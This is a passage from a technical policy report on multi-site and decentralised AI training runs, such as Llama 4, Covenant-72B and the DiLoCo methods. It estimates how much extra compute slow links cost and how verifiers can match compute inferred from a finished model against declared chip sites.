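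*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several. The links between the buildings had only an eighth to a third of the capacity the chips needed to communicate at full speed. This was enough because Meta kept the chips that exchange the most data, those sharing the work of a single layer, within one zone of a building. The buildings exchanged only gradients and parameters, which could be sent while the chips were still computing other layers. As a result, only 11.3% of all traffic crossed between buildings.

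Meta did not use DiLoCo or compressed updates for this. Li and colleagues considered only methods that leave the result of training unchanged, so that the network would not complicate the model developers' work. Such a run needs the same number of operations as it would in one building.

The largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, has 288 billion active parameters, and Meta trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI. That training required at least 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which about 17,000 H100s could supply in 90 days at 40% utilisation. One of Meta's buildings holds tens of thousands of chips, so Behemoth would probably pass the single-site check even if Meta used several buildings to finish sooner.

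Meta's buildings could also be counted as either one site or several, because they are in separate locations but the network between them is fast enough for ordinary training. Google's newer Virgo network makes the distinction even harder to draw. According to Google Cloud, it joins 134,000 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and can extend across several data centres. A declaration that lists chips by address would not show these connections, which is a good reason for the draft treaty's register to include interconnects.

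Shilov reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) that these limits are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres. Li and colleagues expect Meta's next models to need millions of chips in regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart. To prepare for this, they built a test network with spools of fibre up to 500 kilometres long.

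NVIDIA has tested training Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips split evenly between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. Training ran at more than 96% of the speed of the same number of chips in one data centre. By Scher and Thiergart's estimate of power per chip, each half would draw less than 2 megawatts, so neither would stand out among ordinary data centres. But a speed test on a few thousand chips doesn't show that a whole frontier run would go as smoothly.

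Smaller organisations now have links of this quality too. StorageReview reported that WhiteFiber, a cloud provider, connected two of its sites 83 kilometres apart at 111.2 Tbit/s. Internet2's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* describes a 57.6 Tbit/s connection between two research data centres 300 kilometres apart. Neither account names a particular model. In the simulations behind Streaming DiLoCo, data-parallel training of a 100-billion-parameter model needed 300 Gbit/s between sites, and these links have roughly 200 to 370 times that capacity.

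Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites are also better documented than any model trained on them. Epoch AI describes a plan for a wide-area network that would let Microsoft train across several regions, including at a Fairwater site in Wisconsin that should eventually draw several gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that another Fairwater site, in Atlanta, could supply about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second in 8-bit training at 30% utilisation. Over 100 days, that is 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about five times the training compute of xAI's Grok 4. Microsoft would therefore need the network only for training runs much larger than Grok 4's, or to finish a run sooner.

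### One organisation over slower links

A single owner, Google DeepMind, trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States without special fibre. The links carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which existing connections between data centres can usually provide, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). Google has not said how many tokens it used. Even a trillion tokens would require only 7 × 10²² FLOP, so the run probably used hundreds of times less compute than Behemoth.

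Google's Gemma 4 models averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks when trained with Decoupled DiLoCo, compared with 64.4% when trained with ordinary data-parallel training. DeepMind also mixed two generations of TPU in one run without losing quality. Owners can therefore use older chips at other sites to train the same model, and a verifier who counts only an owner's newest chips will miss some of the compute available to that owner.

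The largest model in this group by parameters is Orion-100B, from the company Macrocosmos. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a pipeline of 16 stages, with three machines sharing the work of each stage. The 48 machines each contributed one A100 and were spread across five data centres in the United States. The median machine could upload at 856 Mbit/s and download at 1,322 Mbit/s. Average utilisation during training was 30.8%, and training ran at about 65% of the speed Macrocosmos would expect from the same chips in one place.

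Cruz calls Orion-100B the largest distributed pretraining run over the open internet, but it is the largest only by parameter count. Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The run used 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single H100 at 40% utilisation would take 19 days to do that much computation, although the model would not fit in its memory. 0G, a blockchain company, cites a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, as a demonstration of its DiLoCoX training software. A verifier who ranked runs by parameter count would put both above runs that used hundreds of times more compute.

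The organisation behind a training run need not own any chips. Macrocosmos rented the A100s for Orion-100B from several cloud providers. A register organised by owner would list those chips under the providers' names, and Macrocosmos might have nothing to declare.

### A design for 10 gigawatts

In an October 2025 article, Epoch AI considers whether one company could train a model with 10 gigawatts of power if no single site could supply it. Epoch AI calls this decentralised training, but here it counts as distributed training because there is only one owner. The design places data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. It uses ordinary data-parallel training, with an exchange between sites after every batch.

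- The sites hold about 3.7 million chips with a combined peak speed of 2 × 10²² FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, they supply about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, or 100 times Grok 4's training compute.
- Epoch AI imagines spending this on a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active, and 2,000 trillion tokens. 6ND gives 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.
- Batches of 1.1 billion tokens make about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the sites have to complete one every 4.8 seconds.
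- To lengthen training by no more than 5%, the exchange after each batch has to take less than a quarter of a second.
- A signal needs about 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Sending 72 trillion 16-bit numbers at 6 Pbit/s takes another 190 milliseconds or so, which brings the total to about 0.22 seconds.

6 Pbit/s is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, far less than the data centres, at about $90 billion, or the servers, at $150 billion. The five-day delay assumes that communication never overlaps with computation, so a run that overlaps them could lose less time.

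The batch size is the weakest assumption in this calculation. Larger batches leave more time for each exchange, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Epoch AI extrapolates this limit from much smaller training runs, and DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was only 63 million tokens. If the limit were a quarter as high, the sites would have to exchange gradients four times as often and need more than four times the bandwidth, because the signal's travel time would stay the same. The network would still cost far less than the servers.

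Epoch AI nevertheless expected companies to build the largest single sites they could before turning to designs like this. More sites mean more permits, more links that can fail and more complicated software, and a future training method might need faster communication than long-distance links allow. But power companies often prefer several moderate customers to one very large one, and connecting a load above 200 megawatts to the grid can take more than 55 months. Epoch AI guessed that single sites would grow to about a gigawatt, and that clusters above 10 gigawatts would combine sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

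At least one developer, Meta, has moved sooner than that. Li and colleagues write that power needs and grid constraints already prevent single locations from supporting hundreds of thousands of chips working in sync. That is too strong as a general claim, because Epoch AI puts Anthropic's New Carlisle site at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Companies are building both very large single sites and links between them, and a developer that has both can use whichever is free.

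### Runs that pool many owners' chips

Public figures are much better for runs with many contributors, because these projects have to recruit strangers. The table below covers the main pretraining runs. Token counts for the three Pluralis models come from the company's *What is Agora?*, and details of Teutonic-I come from Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. The other figures come from *Covenant-72B*, except for compute, which is calculated as 6ND. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

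| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | – |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8 billion | 531.8 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | – |
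| Teutonic-I | August 2026 | 8.6 billion | – | – | 75.3% |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | – |

Prime Intellect chose the contributors to INTELLECT-1, who supplied at most 112 H100s between them. The model's quality was modest but not unusually poor for its compute. It matches Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model trained conventionally with similar compute at about the same time, on Epoch AI's combined capability score.

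The start-up Nous Research trained Consilience 40B with DeMo on its Psyche network, again with approved contributors. The model took almost five times as much compute to train as INTELLECT-1 but did worse, scoring no better than guessing on MMLU. The tested version came from the project's first run, and it is unclear whether the data, the method or something else caused the low score. A verifier who inferred the model's compute from this score would get a figure far too low.

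Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs by compute and the first at its scale that anyone could join. The company Covenant AI organised it on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency. Each participant trained a full copy of the model with SparseLoCo. Validation software tested whether each update improved the model, and up to 20 updates went into each merge. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, over links of 110 Mbit/s up and 500 Mbit/s down. Their chips therefore spent about 94.5% of the time computing.

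BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the participants as a few dozen anonymous miners on home internet connections. The connections may have run at household speeds, but every participant needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, which Cruz estimates cost about $50 an hour to rent. Cruz concludes that almost nobody could take part in practice.

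Nobody knows how many owners there were, which matters more to a verifier. The blockchain recorded at least 70 participant IDs over the whole run, but IDs can change hands and one person can hold several, so the number of people could be higher or lower. On average, 24.4 participants were submitting updates at any time, but only 16.9 had theirs included. About 30% of active participants were therefore using their chips without contributing to that round's model.

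Covenant-72B is comparable in quality to older models that companies trained in single clusters. Llama 2 70B, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, scored 65.6% on MMLU, and LLM360's K2, which took about 5.5 × 10²³, scored 65.5%. Covenant-72B scored higher than both on MMLU but lower than both on other tests, such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The three models were trained on different data, so comparing them is a poor way to measure how much the slow links reduced Covenant-72B's quality. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, writes that users would have welcomed the model in 2023 or 2024 but that it looks somewhat old-fashioned in 2026.

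Pluralis splits a model's layers among participants so that people with ordinary graphics cards can join. Its runs are small, and outsiders supply less of the hardware than the word "community" suggests. At one point during the Pluralis-8B run, the company's live dashboard showed 61 machines with a combined peak speed of 28.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of 28 H100s. Pluralis operated 92% of this capacity, and everyone else together contributed the equivalent of about two H100s. In a reconciliation, this run would look like a small company's own project with a few outside contributors.

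Some projects spread only the later stages of training. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated answers used to improve an existing model, QwQ-32B. Prime Intellect ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster. Nous Research used its Psyche network for all the post-training of Hermes 4.3, which builds on an existing 36-billion-parameter model. For both INTELLECT-2 and Hermes 4.3, most of the compute probably came from the original developer's pretraining, so a verifier has to find out which model each was built on before looking for the chips.

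Teutonic-I is the oddest case because its contributors trained separately. Between June and August 2026, Bittensor miners competed to improve a shared model. Each took the current best version, trained it further on whatever chips and data they liked, and submitted the result. A submission challenged the current best and replaced it only if tests showed a clear improvement. Of 2,163 challenges, 203 succeeded, and the best version overall came from the 191st success.

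This method hardly depends on link speed, since a miner only has to download a model and later upload a new one. It also leaves no total for training compute, because nobody had to report tokens or hardware, and the finished model contains the work of a long chain of winners but none of the losing challengers' work. Teutonic-I beat Covenant-72B on MMLU with less than an eighth of the parameters. The developers have not documented the training data or checked it for test questions, so part of the lead may come from training on those questions.

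### How far behind the frontier are they?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models of the time, such as Grok 4. Since 2020, the compute used in the largest such run had grown 600,000-fold, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute had grown 5-fold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 4 each year and close in about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half.

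The networks' speed tells a less favourable story. Epoch AI estimated that Covenant AI's network was training at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The settings in *Covenant-72B* imply a much lower speed:

- In each round, a participant took 30 steps of 192 text sequences with 2,048 tokens each, or 11.8 million tokens.
- Twenty participants together processed 236 million tokens.
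- A round lasted 20 minutes plus 70 seconds, so the network processed about 186,000 tokens per second.
- At 6 × 72 billion operations per token, that is 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

The calculated speed is less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate and nearly 4,000 times lower than that of its frontier data centre. Some participants had more than eight chips, so the true speed could be somewhat higher, but it is very unlikely to be 11 times higher. The gap may arise because Epoch AI counted the chips' peak speed, perhaps in 8-bit arithmetic.

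Epoch AI doubted that decentralised projects could collect enough chips to keep growing at this rate. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of them, so idle chips elsewhere could in principle provide more compute than any single site. To estimate how many chips a project might attract, Epoch AI looked at two networks that had recruited huge numbers of computers.

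Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, comparable to the training compute of GPT-4 or Llama 3, if every operation went into training. If the figure is closer to the hardware's maximum speed and a training run achieved 30% of it, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

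Bitcoin's rewards have drawn about $30 billion of investment in mining machines and buildings. The machines can't train AI models, but Epoch AI estimates that the same sum would buy a gigawatt site capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP run. To attract that much investment, a training network would have to pay participants as much as they could earn from Bitcoin. Bitcoin's own rules create its rewards, but a training network depends on money from customers or from investors in its cryptocurrency.

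With these two cases as the lower and upper ends, Epoch AI concluded that networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, which would allow runs 50 to 5,000 times larger if the runs also lasted longer. At the current growth rate of 20-fold a year, runs would become that much larger in about 1.3 to 2.8 years, not the three to six years Epoch AI expected. Its estimate fits a 4-fold annual rate, which is how fast the gap closes rather than how fast the runs grow. With the correction, the networks would reach their limits before the gap had closed, which makes the forecast less favourable to decentralised training.

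The 2026 runs fit the doubts better than they fit growth of 20-fold a year. Covenant-72B was already under way when Epoch AI made its forecast, so its completion in March does not count as new growth. If the compute record had kept rising 20-fold a year after that, it would have reached about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December. Instead, Pluralis-8B used about 19 times less compute than Covenant-72B, and Pluralis-13B used almost 100 times less. Teutonic-I's total is unknown. If frontier training compute kept growing 5-fold a year after Grok 4, it reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, more than 5,000 times the compute used for Covenant-72B.

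The trend may not have ended, despite nine months without a new record, because records come in jumps and another large run could already be in progress. But this pause had a specific cause. BlockEden.xyz reports that Covenant AI's founder left Bittensor in April 2026 in a dispute over who controlled it. The remaining community announced a run with 1 trillion parameters for May, but the model it produced that summer, Teutonic-I, had 8.6 billion. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, by greyAll, describes a planned successor with 110 billion parameters, of which only about 7.3 billion would be active. The first published version of that model contained only random numbers.

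Chips are probably not the tightest limit now. Gensyn, a marketplace for computing power, reported capacity equivalent to more than 5,000 H100s when it opened in April 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz. At 40% utilisation, these could supply about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, over 30 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Organisers would still have to pay for the chips and get them all to work on one model.

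### Which group matters more for accounting today?

Runs by one owner at several sites matter more than runs shared among many owners, because they already include frontier models. Llama 4 used more than 100,000 chips across several buildings. Covenant-72B was trained by 70 strangers using a public blockchain, but about 150 H100s could have supplied all of its compute in 90 days. Those chips would draw about 180 kilowatts and fit in one room, and training such a model in secret would be easier there. If a rule covers runs this small, the verifier's main problem is their size, and the number of owners adds little difficulty.

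The large companies also have a stronger reason to spread out. They need more electricity than one place can easily provide, and the fibre to connect their sites costs less than 1% of what the buildings cost. Epoch AI expects them to avoid the open internet because they can afford something more efficient. Their multi-site runs should therefore use chips joined by dedicated cables and be covered by a small number of declarations. The main exception is rented capacity, where the developer and the chip owner are different companies.

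Runs with many owners could become more important if rules covered smaller models. Epoch AI points out that any regulation that relies on training happening in large data centres would miss models small enough to train over the internet. On present evidence, the limit for such models is around 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and with Folding@home's peak capacity it would rise to about 10²⁵ FLOP.

Enforcement would also be harder, because a regulator may have no organisation to deal with. After Covenant AI left Bittensor, miners used open-source code to restart the three projects it had run there, without a central operator.

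## How much extra compute does a multi-site run use?

A training run over several sites can waste compute in two ways. The chips may sit idle while they wait for updates, which lowers utilisation. They may also be busy all the time but improve the model less with each operation than chips at a single site would. The efficiency factor, e, covers only the loss from less useful operations:

compute a single-site run would need = e × compute spent

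The multi-site run and the single-site run must reach the same quality. If e is 0.8, a multi-site run that used 10²⁴ FLOP produced a model that one site could have trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The multi-site run therefore used 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as much compute.

Ordinary data-parallel training does the same calculation wherever the chips are, so the efficiency factor e is 1 for a run like Meta's Llama 4, even though it used several buildings. Such a run can still lose some utilisation, as NVIDIA's test over 1,000 kilometres did. The factor matters for methods such as DiLoCo, which change the calculation.

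### Why each operation achieves less

Replicas drift apart while they train alone, which is one source of lost efficiency. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, varied the number of inner steps per exchange, H, from 1 to 300. Exchanging after every step worked worst. Among the larger values of H, the model's loss rose with H, but it rose less for larger models.

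Estimates of the damage from drift vary widely. In the original DiLoCo experiments, perplexity barely rose as H increased. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which used different models and data, reports a much steeper rise, from 18.65 at H = 100 to 22.67 at H = 500 and 28.17 at H = 1,000 after 10 billion tokens of training. H alone evidently doesn't determine the damage, but it is unclear which difference between the experiments matters.

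With many replicas, most of the added loss appears even without drift. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) trained a 178-million-parameter model. Its replicas exchanged updates after every step, so they had no time to drift. With AdamW, the loss rose from 2.880 in data-parallel training to 2.932 with eight replicas and 3.157 with 64. When the replicas took 30 steps between exchanges, the losses were not much worse, at 2.952 and 3.208. The comparison is rough because the one-step runs used plain averaging without outer momentum.

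The penalty appears because the replicas share a batch of fixed size. With 64 replicas, each processes only 1/64 of the batch, so its gradient is much noisier. With plain gradient descent and an exchange after every step, the extra noise would do no harm, because averaging the replicas' steps gives the same result as averaging their gradients. AdamW breaks this equivalence because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so large and small gradients produce steps of similar length.

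Suppose two replicas compute gradients of 3 and −1 for the same parameter. Data-parallel training averages them to 1 and takes a normal step. If each replica instead took its own step, using an extreme version of AdamW that kept only the sign of each gradient, the two would move equally far in opposite directions and their average change would be zero.

*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) proves for simplified data that, even with plain gradient descent, multiple replicas that each take several steps alone produce noisier updates than one replica with the same total batch and settings.

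Better ways of combining the changes can recover some of the loss. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) compares DiLoCo to merging separately trained models, where conflicting changes interfere with each other. The paper's method, IsoLoCo, rescales the averaged change so that no direction dominates. In tests with up to 128 replicas, IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo grew with the number of replicas.

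Google's team tried the merging method behind IsoLoCo in its own system, and it did worse than averaging. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the changes from different learners are almost at right angles to each other, so the average of M changes is about 1/√M as long as each one, or about 35% with eight learners. The team therefore averages the lengths and directions separately. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

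Compressing updates loses information too, though very little at 4 bits per value.

Overlapping communication with training can use more compute, because replicas then work with late or incomplete information. *LACCO* (2026) compares several ways of doing this on a model with 134 million parameters and 16 replicas. Standard DiLoCo reached a loss of 3.143. LACCO, the new method, was close behind at 3.154, while two older methods did worse, at 3.353 and 3.445. A developer can therefore reduce idle time and still need more chip time overall if the quality of the updates falls enough.

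### What the DiLoCo scaling laws found

Charles and colleagues made the most systematic measurements. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using data-parallel training and DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight replicas. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, and the replicas exchanged updates every 30 steps. They searched for the best learning rates and batch size for every combination, so poor tuning should not explain the differences. They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using at most four replicas and settings predicted from the smaller models.

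Their results are losses, which have to be converted into compute to give e. With D = 20N, the formula C = 6ND becomes C = 120N². In their data-parallel runs, loss fell in proportion to N^−0.0953, and therefore to about C^−0.048. Solving for the compute that would have produced the multi-site model's loss gives:

e ≈ (single-site loss / multi-site loss)²¹

The high power means that small differences in loss matter. A loss only 1% higher is what a single site would have reached with about 19% less compute. The table shows how much DiLoCo's loss differed from that of data-parallel training, with the resulting e in brackets:

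| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% (0.87) | +2.0% (0.66) | +3.9% (0.45) |
| 550 million | +0.2% (0.97) | +0.7% (0.85) | +1.7% (0.70) |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% (1.03) | +0.3% (0.95) | +1.1% (0.80) |
| 10 billion | −0.2% (1.04) | +0.3% (0.94) | – |

e falls as replicas are added and rises with model size. With eight replicas, the extra compute drops from more than 120% for the smallest model to 25% for the one with 2.4 billion parameters. With two replicas, large models do slightly better than they do with data-parallel training, so e is above 1.

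The efficiency gain in that last result comes from the outer step rather than from splitting the run, and the outer step also helps when there is only one replica. A single site could therefore use DiLoCo too, and Charles and colleagues found that single-replica DiLoCo beat data-parallel training at every size they tuned. Compared with that stronger baseline, eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters have an e of about 0.74 instead of 0.80.

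With four replicas, the penalty was about 0.3% at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters, so it may not keep shrinking as models grow. Better tuning might have lowered the loss of the two largest models, which used predicted settings, but data-parallel training at those sizes used predicted settings too.

The conversion is also less reliable for large models. The fitted curve falls towards zero loss, but actual loss has a minimum above zero because text is never fully predictable. As models approach that minimum, each further 1% reduction in loss takes more compute, so the same percentage penalty in loss would mean a lower e.

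The formula can also convert the extra loss from compression into extra compute. Google measured 0.09% higher loss with 4-bit updates, which corresponds to about 2% more compute. When SparseLoCo sent only 0.78% of the values, its extra loss meant that the run used roughly twice the compute one site would have needed to reach the same loss.

### From eight replicas to thousands

Epoch AI interprets the same scaling laws to mean that going from one replica to eight loses a factor of 1.5 in compute. If every further eightfold increase loses another factor of 1.5, then 10,000 replicas need about 6 times the compute of a single site, so e is about 0.17. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive.

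The figure of 1.5 is roughly an average over model sizes. Charles and colleagues fitted a law in which loss is proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116, where N is the number of parameters and M is the number of replicas. By this law, eight replicas need 1.6 times the compute of one to reach the same loss, and 10,000 replicas need almost 9 times as much. But the law assumes that adding replicas raises loss by the same percentage at every model size, which their measurements contradict. A formula that let this percentage vary with model size predicted the loss of the 2.4-billion-parameter models more accurately.

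That study also tested at most eight replicas, and ten thousand is 1,250 times as many. Belilovsky and colleagues tested up to 96, with a model of 512 million parameters. At eight replicas, AdamW's loss was 1.7% higher than that of data-parallel training, the same gap Charles and colleagues had found for a model of similar size. At 96 replicas, the loss was 12% higher, while the joint law predicts only about 5%.

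The 96-replica run used about 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and reached a loss of 2.958. A data-parallel run of a much smaller model, with 178 million parameters, reached a lower loss, 2.880, with an eighth of that compute. So e was below 0.12 with only 96 replicas, which is worse than Epoch AI's estimate for 10,000 replicas.

A different optimiser removed most of the penalty. Belilovsky and colleagues also used SPlus, which spreads the noise in each replica's update more evenly across directions so that less of it survives the averaging. With SPlus, the loss at 96 replicas was 2.663, only 2% above that of data-parallel training with the same optimiser. The value of e then depends on which single-site run one compares it with. Using the two model sizes to estimate how quickly loss falls with compute gives:

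- 0.85 against data-parallel training with AdamW, which reached 2.646
- 0.62 against data-parallel training with SPlus, which reached 2.610
- 0.42 against data-parallel training with SOAP, the best single-site optimiser tested, which reached 2.563

The relevant baseline for a verifier is the kind of model used to fit the curve that converts quality into compute. If those models were trained with AdamW, 0.85 is the right figure here.

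Belilovsky and colleagues kept the total batch the same as they added replicas, so with 96 replicas, each processed only about 21,000 tokens per step. Charles and colleagues, who chose the best batch size for each number of replicas, found that DiLoCo works well with larger batches than data-parallel training does. A large run could therefore give each replica a reasonable share of the batch. In Covenant-72B, for example, each participant processed about 390,000 tokens per step. The penalty at 96 replicas may therefore reflect the small share per replica as much as the number of sites.

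A replica can span many chips, so a run can have fewer replicas than chips. A company with eight large data centres can treat each centre as one replica, however many chips the centre holds. A run would reach Epoch AI's 10,000 replicas only if it used thousands of small contributors and each trained a full copy of the model.

### Eight learners on benchmarks

Decoupled DiLoCo seems to have no penalty at all with eight replicas. Its developers compared it with data-parallel training on models of three sizes, with the same tokens for both methods, and concluded that it matched data-parallel training every time. The scores below are averages over seven text tests and seven image tests:

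| Parameters | Tokens | Text, data-parallel | Text, eight learners | Images, data-parallel | Images, eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The match is good for text but less convincing for images, where eight learners did worse at all three sizes. On text, their small leads at 5 and 9 billion parameters come from a single test of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ, and without it they are slightly behind at both sizes.

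These scores are too noisy to rule out the penalty that Charles and colleagues measured. When the team gave the 2-billion-parameter model ten times as many tokens in data-parallel training, its text average rose by 6.7 points. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, an e of 0.8 would lower the text average by about 0.65 points and the image average by about 0.9. Random variation is at least that large. With eight learners, the same model scored 54.4 on text in a run without failures and 55.4 in a run with constant simulated failures, which should not have raised its score.

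So the two studies conflict much less than their conclusions suggest. Loss is more sensitive to small differences than a benchmark average because it is averaged over an enormous number of predictions, far more than the number of questions in a benchmark. An e between 0.8 and 1 would fit both studies' results for models of a few billion parameters.

Some of the remaining difference may be real. Decoupled DiLoCo combines updates better, exchanges part of the model at every step, and was tested on models up to 9 billion parameters. Longer training also seems to help. After 1.3 trillion tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model with eight learners scored 64.9 on text and 52.1 on images, against 64.5 and 50.6 for data-parallel training. In the Streaming DiLoCo paper, Douillard and colleagues likewise found almost no difference in loss at 1 billion parameters (2.49 for data-parallel training and 2.48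 for the streaming version).

All of this evidence comes from small runs. The largest comparison with eight learners used 3 × 10²² FLOP to train a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

### How this biases estimates from a finished model

If a verifier infers compute from a model's quality, the result is the compute a single site would have needed. The sites actually spent 1/e times as much. The 2.4-billion-parameter model that Charles and colleagues trained with eight replicas shows the size of the error:

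- The run used 6 × 2.4 billion × 48 billion = 6.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
- With e = 0.80, its loss matches that of a single-site run with 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
- A verifier who knows only the loss therefore infers 5.5 × 10²⁰, and has to divide by 0.80 to get the true figure.

For a model that appears to have taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Llama 3.1-405B did, the verifier would expect about 12,200 H100s over 90 days. If the developer used eight replicas with the same e, the actual number of H100s would be about 15,300. With Epoch AI's sixfold penalty, it would be about 73,000.

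Even the best estimates in Epoch AI's database are uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction, so a 25% error hardly matters, but a sixfold error does. The sixfold error always makes the run look smaller than it was.

Estimates from known parameter and token counts don't have this bias. The formula 6ND counts the operations that the chips performed, whether or not these were useful, so dividing the result by e would count the penalty twice. But 6ND says nothing about waiting time. For INTELLECT-1:

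- The run's training compute was 6 × 10²² FLOP.
- An H100 that achieves 40% of its peak speed while computing needs about 41,700 hours for this.
- With machines on several continents, the chips were computing 83% of the time.
- The run therefore occupied about 50,200 H100-hours, 20% more than the operations alone suggest.

A verifier who measured utilisation over the whole run, pauses included, would already have counted this time and should not add it again.

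Discarded work is harder to account for, because the amount missing from the estimate depends on which tokens the developer counts. In Covenant-72B, merges included updates from only 16.9 of the 24.4 active participants on average. If the published 1.1 trillion tokens cover only the included updates, the chips performed about 44% more operations than 6ND gives, or 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 4.8 × 10²³. Decoupled DiLoCo can also lose work, because each merged fragment overwrites the recent changes of any learner that missed the merge.

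### Whether the weights show how many sites took part

The verifier needs e to correct an estimate based on quality, and e depends on the number of replicas. None of these studies describes a way to tell from a finished model's weights how many sites trained it.

Data-parallel training across sites probably leaves no trace in the weights, because the calculation is the same as at one site apart from rounding. DiLoCo changes the weights, but its effect on quality is a poor indication that it was used. With two replicas, every model above 300 million parameters had a loss within about 0.2% of data-parallel training. Changing the optimiser from AdamW to SOAP made a 3% difference in Belilovsky and colleagues' single-site runs.

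More replicas have a larger effect, but the verifier would see only a model that is somewhat weak for its size and training data, which could also result from poor data or poor tuning. Unless the developer's training records show how many replicas there were, the verifier has to assume a range for e.

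## Can compute inferred from a model still be matched to declared chips?

Compute inferred from a model can still be matched to declared chips, but the verifier has to choose between comparing the estimate with each declared site separately and with all of them together. The two comparisons can give opposite results for the same model and chips.

Let E be the compute inferred from the model's quality, which is what a single-site run would have needed. Let K₁, K₂, … Kₙ be the compute that each of n declared sites could have supplied during the run, and let e be the efficiency factor. The tests are then:

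single-site test: the largest K ≥ E

summed test: K₁ + K₂ + … + Kₙ ≥ E / e

| Test | If the model passes | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Single-site | At least one declared site could have trained it alone | No declared site could have trained it alone, so several sites or some undeclared chips took part |
| Summed | The declared chips could have trained it together, if they were free | The declared chips fall short even together, so undeclared chips probably took part |

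A failure can also have a more ordinary cause, such as an estimate that is too high or a run that lasted longer than the verifier assumed. Passing the check does not prove that the declared chips did the work.

Only the summed test divides by e, because a run at one site loses nothing to slow links. An estimate from 6ND already includes the wasted operations, so the summed test uses it without dividing by e.

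The summed test is usually easier to pass, but not always. Suppose a developer has a main site that could supply 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a small one that could supply 10²⁵. With E = 10²⁶ and e = 0.8, the summed test requires 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the two sites together could supply only 1.2 × 10²⁶. The model fails the test, although the main site could have trained it alone. The verifier should therefore start with the single-site test and apply the summed test only to models that fail it. Strictly, a model has a possible origin if any group of declared sites could have supplied E/e, using the value of e that suits that group.

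### Five sites of 8,000 chips

In an invented example, a developer declares five sites with 8,000 H100s each and releases a model for which the verifier infers E = 10²⁶ FLOP. The verifier assumes a run of 100 days at 40% utilisation.

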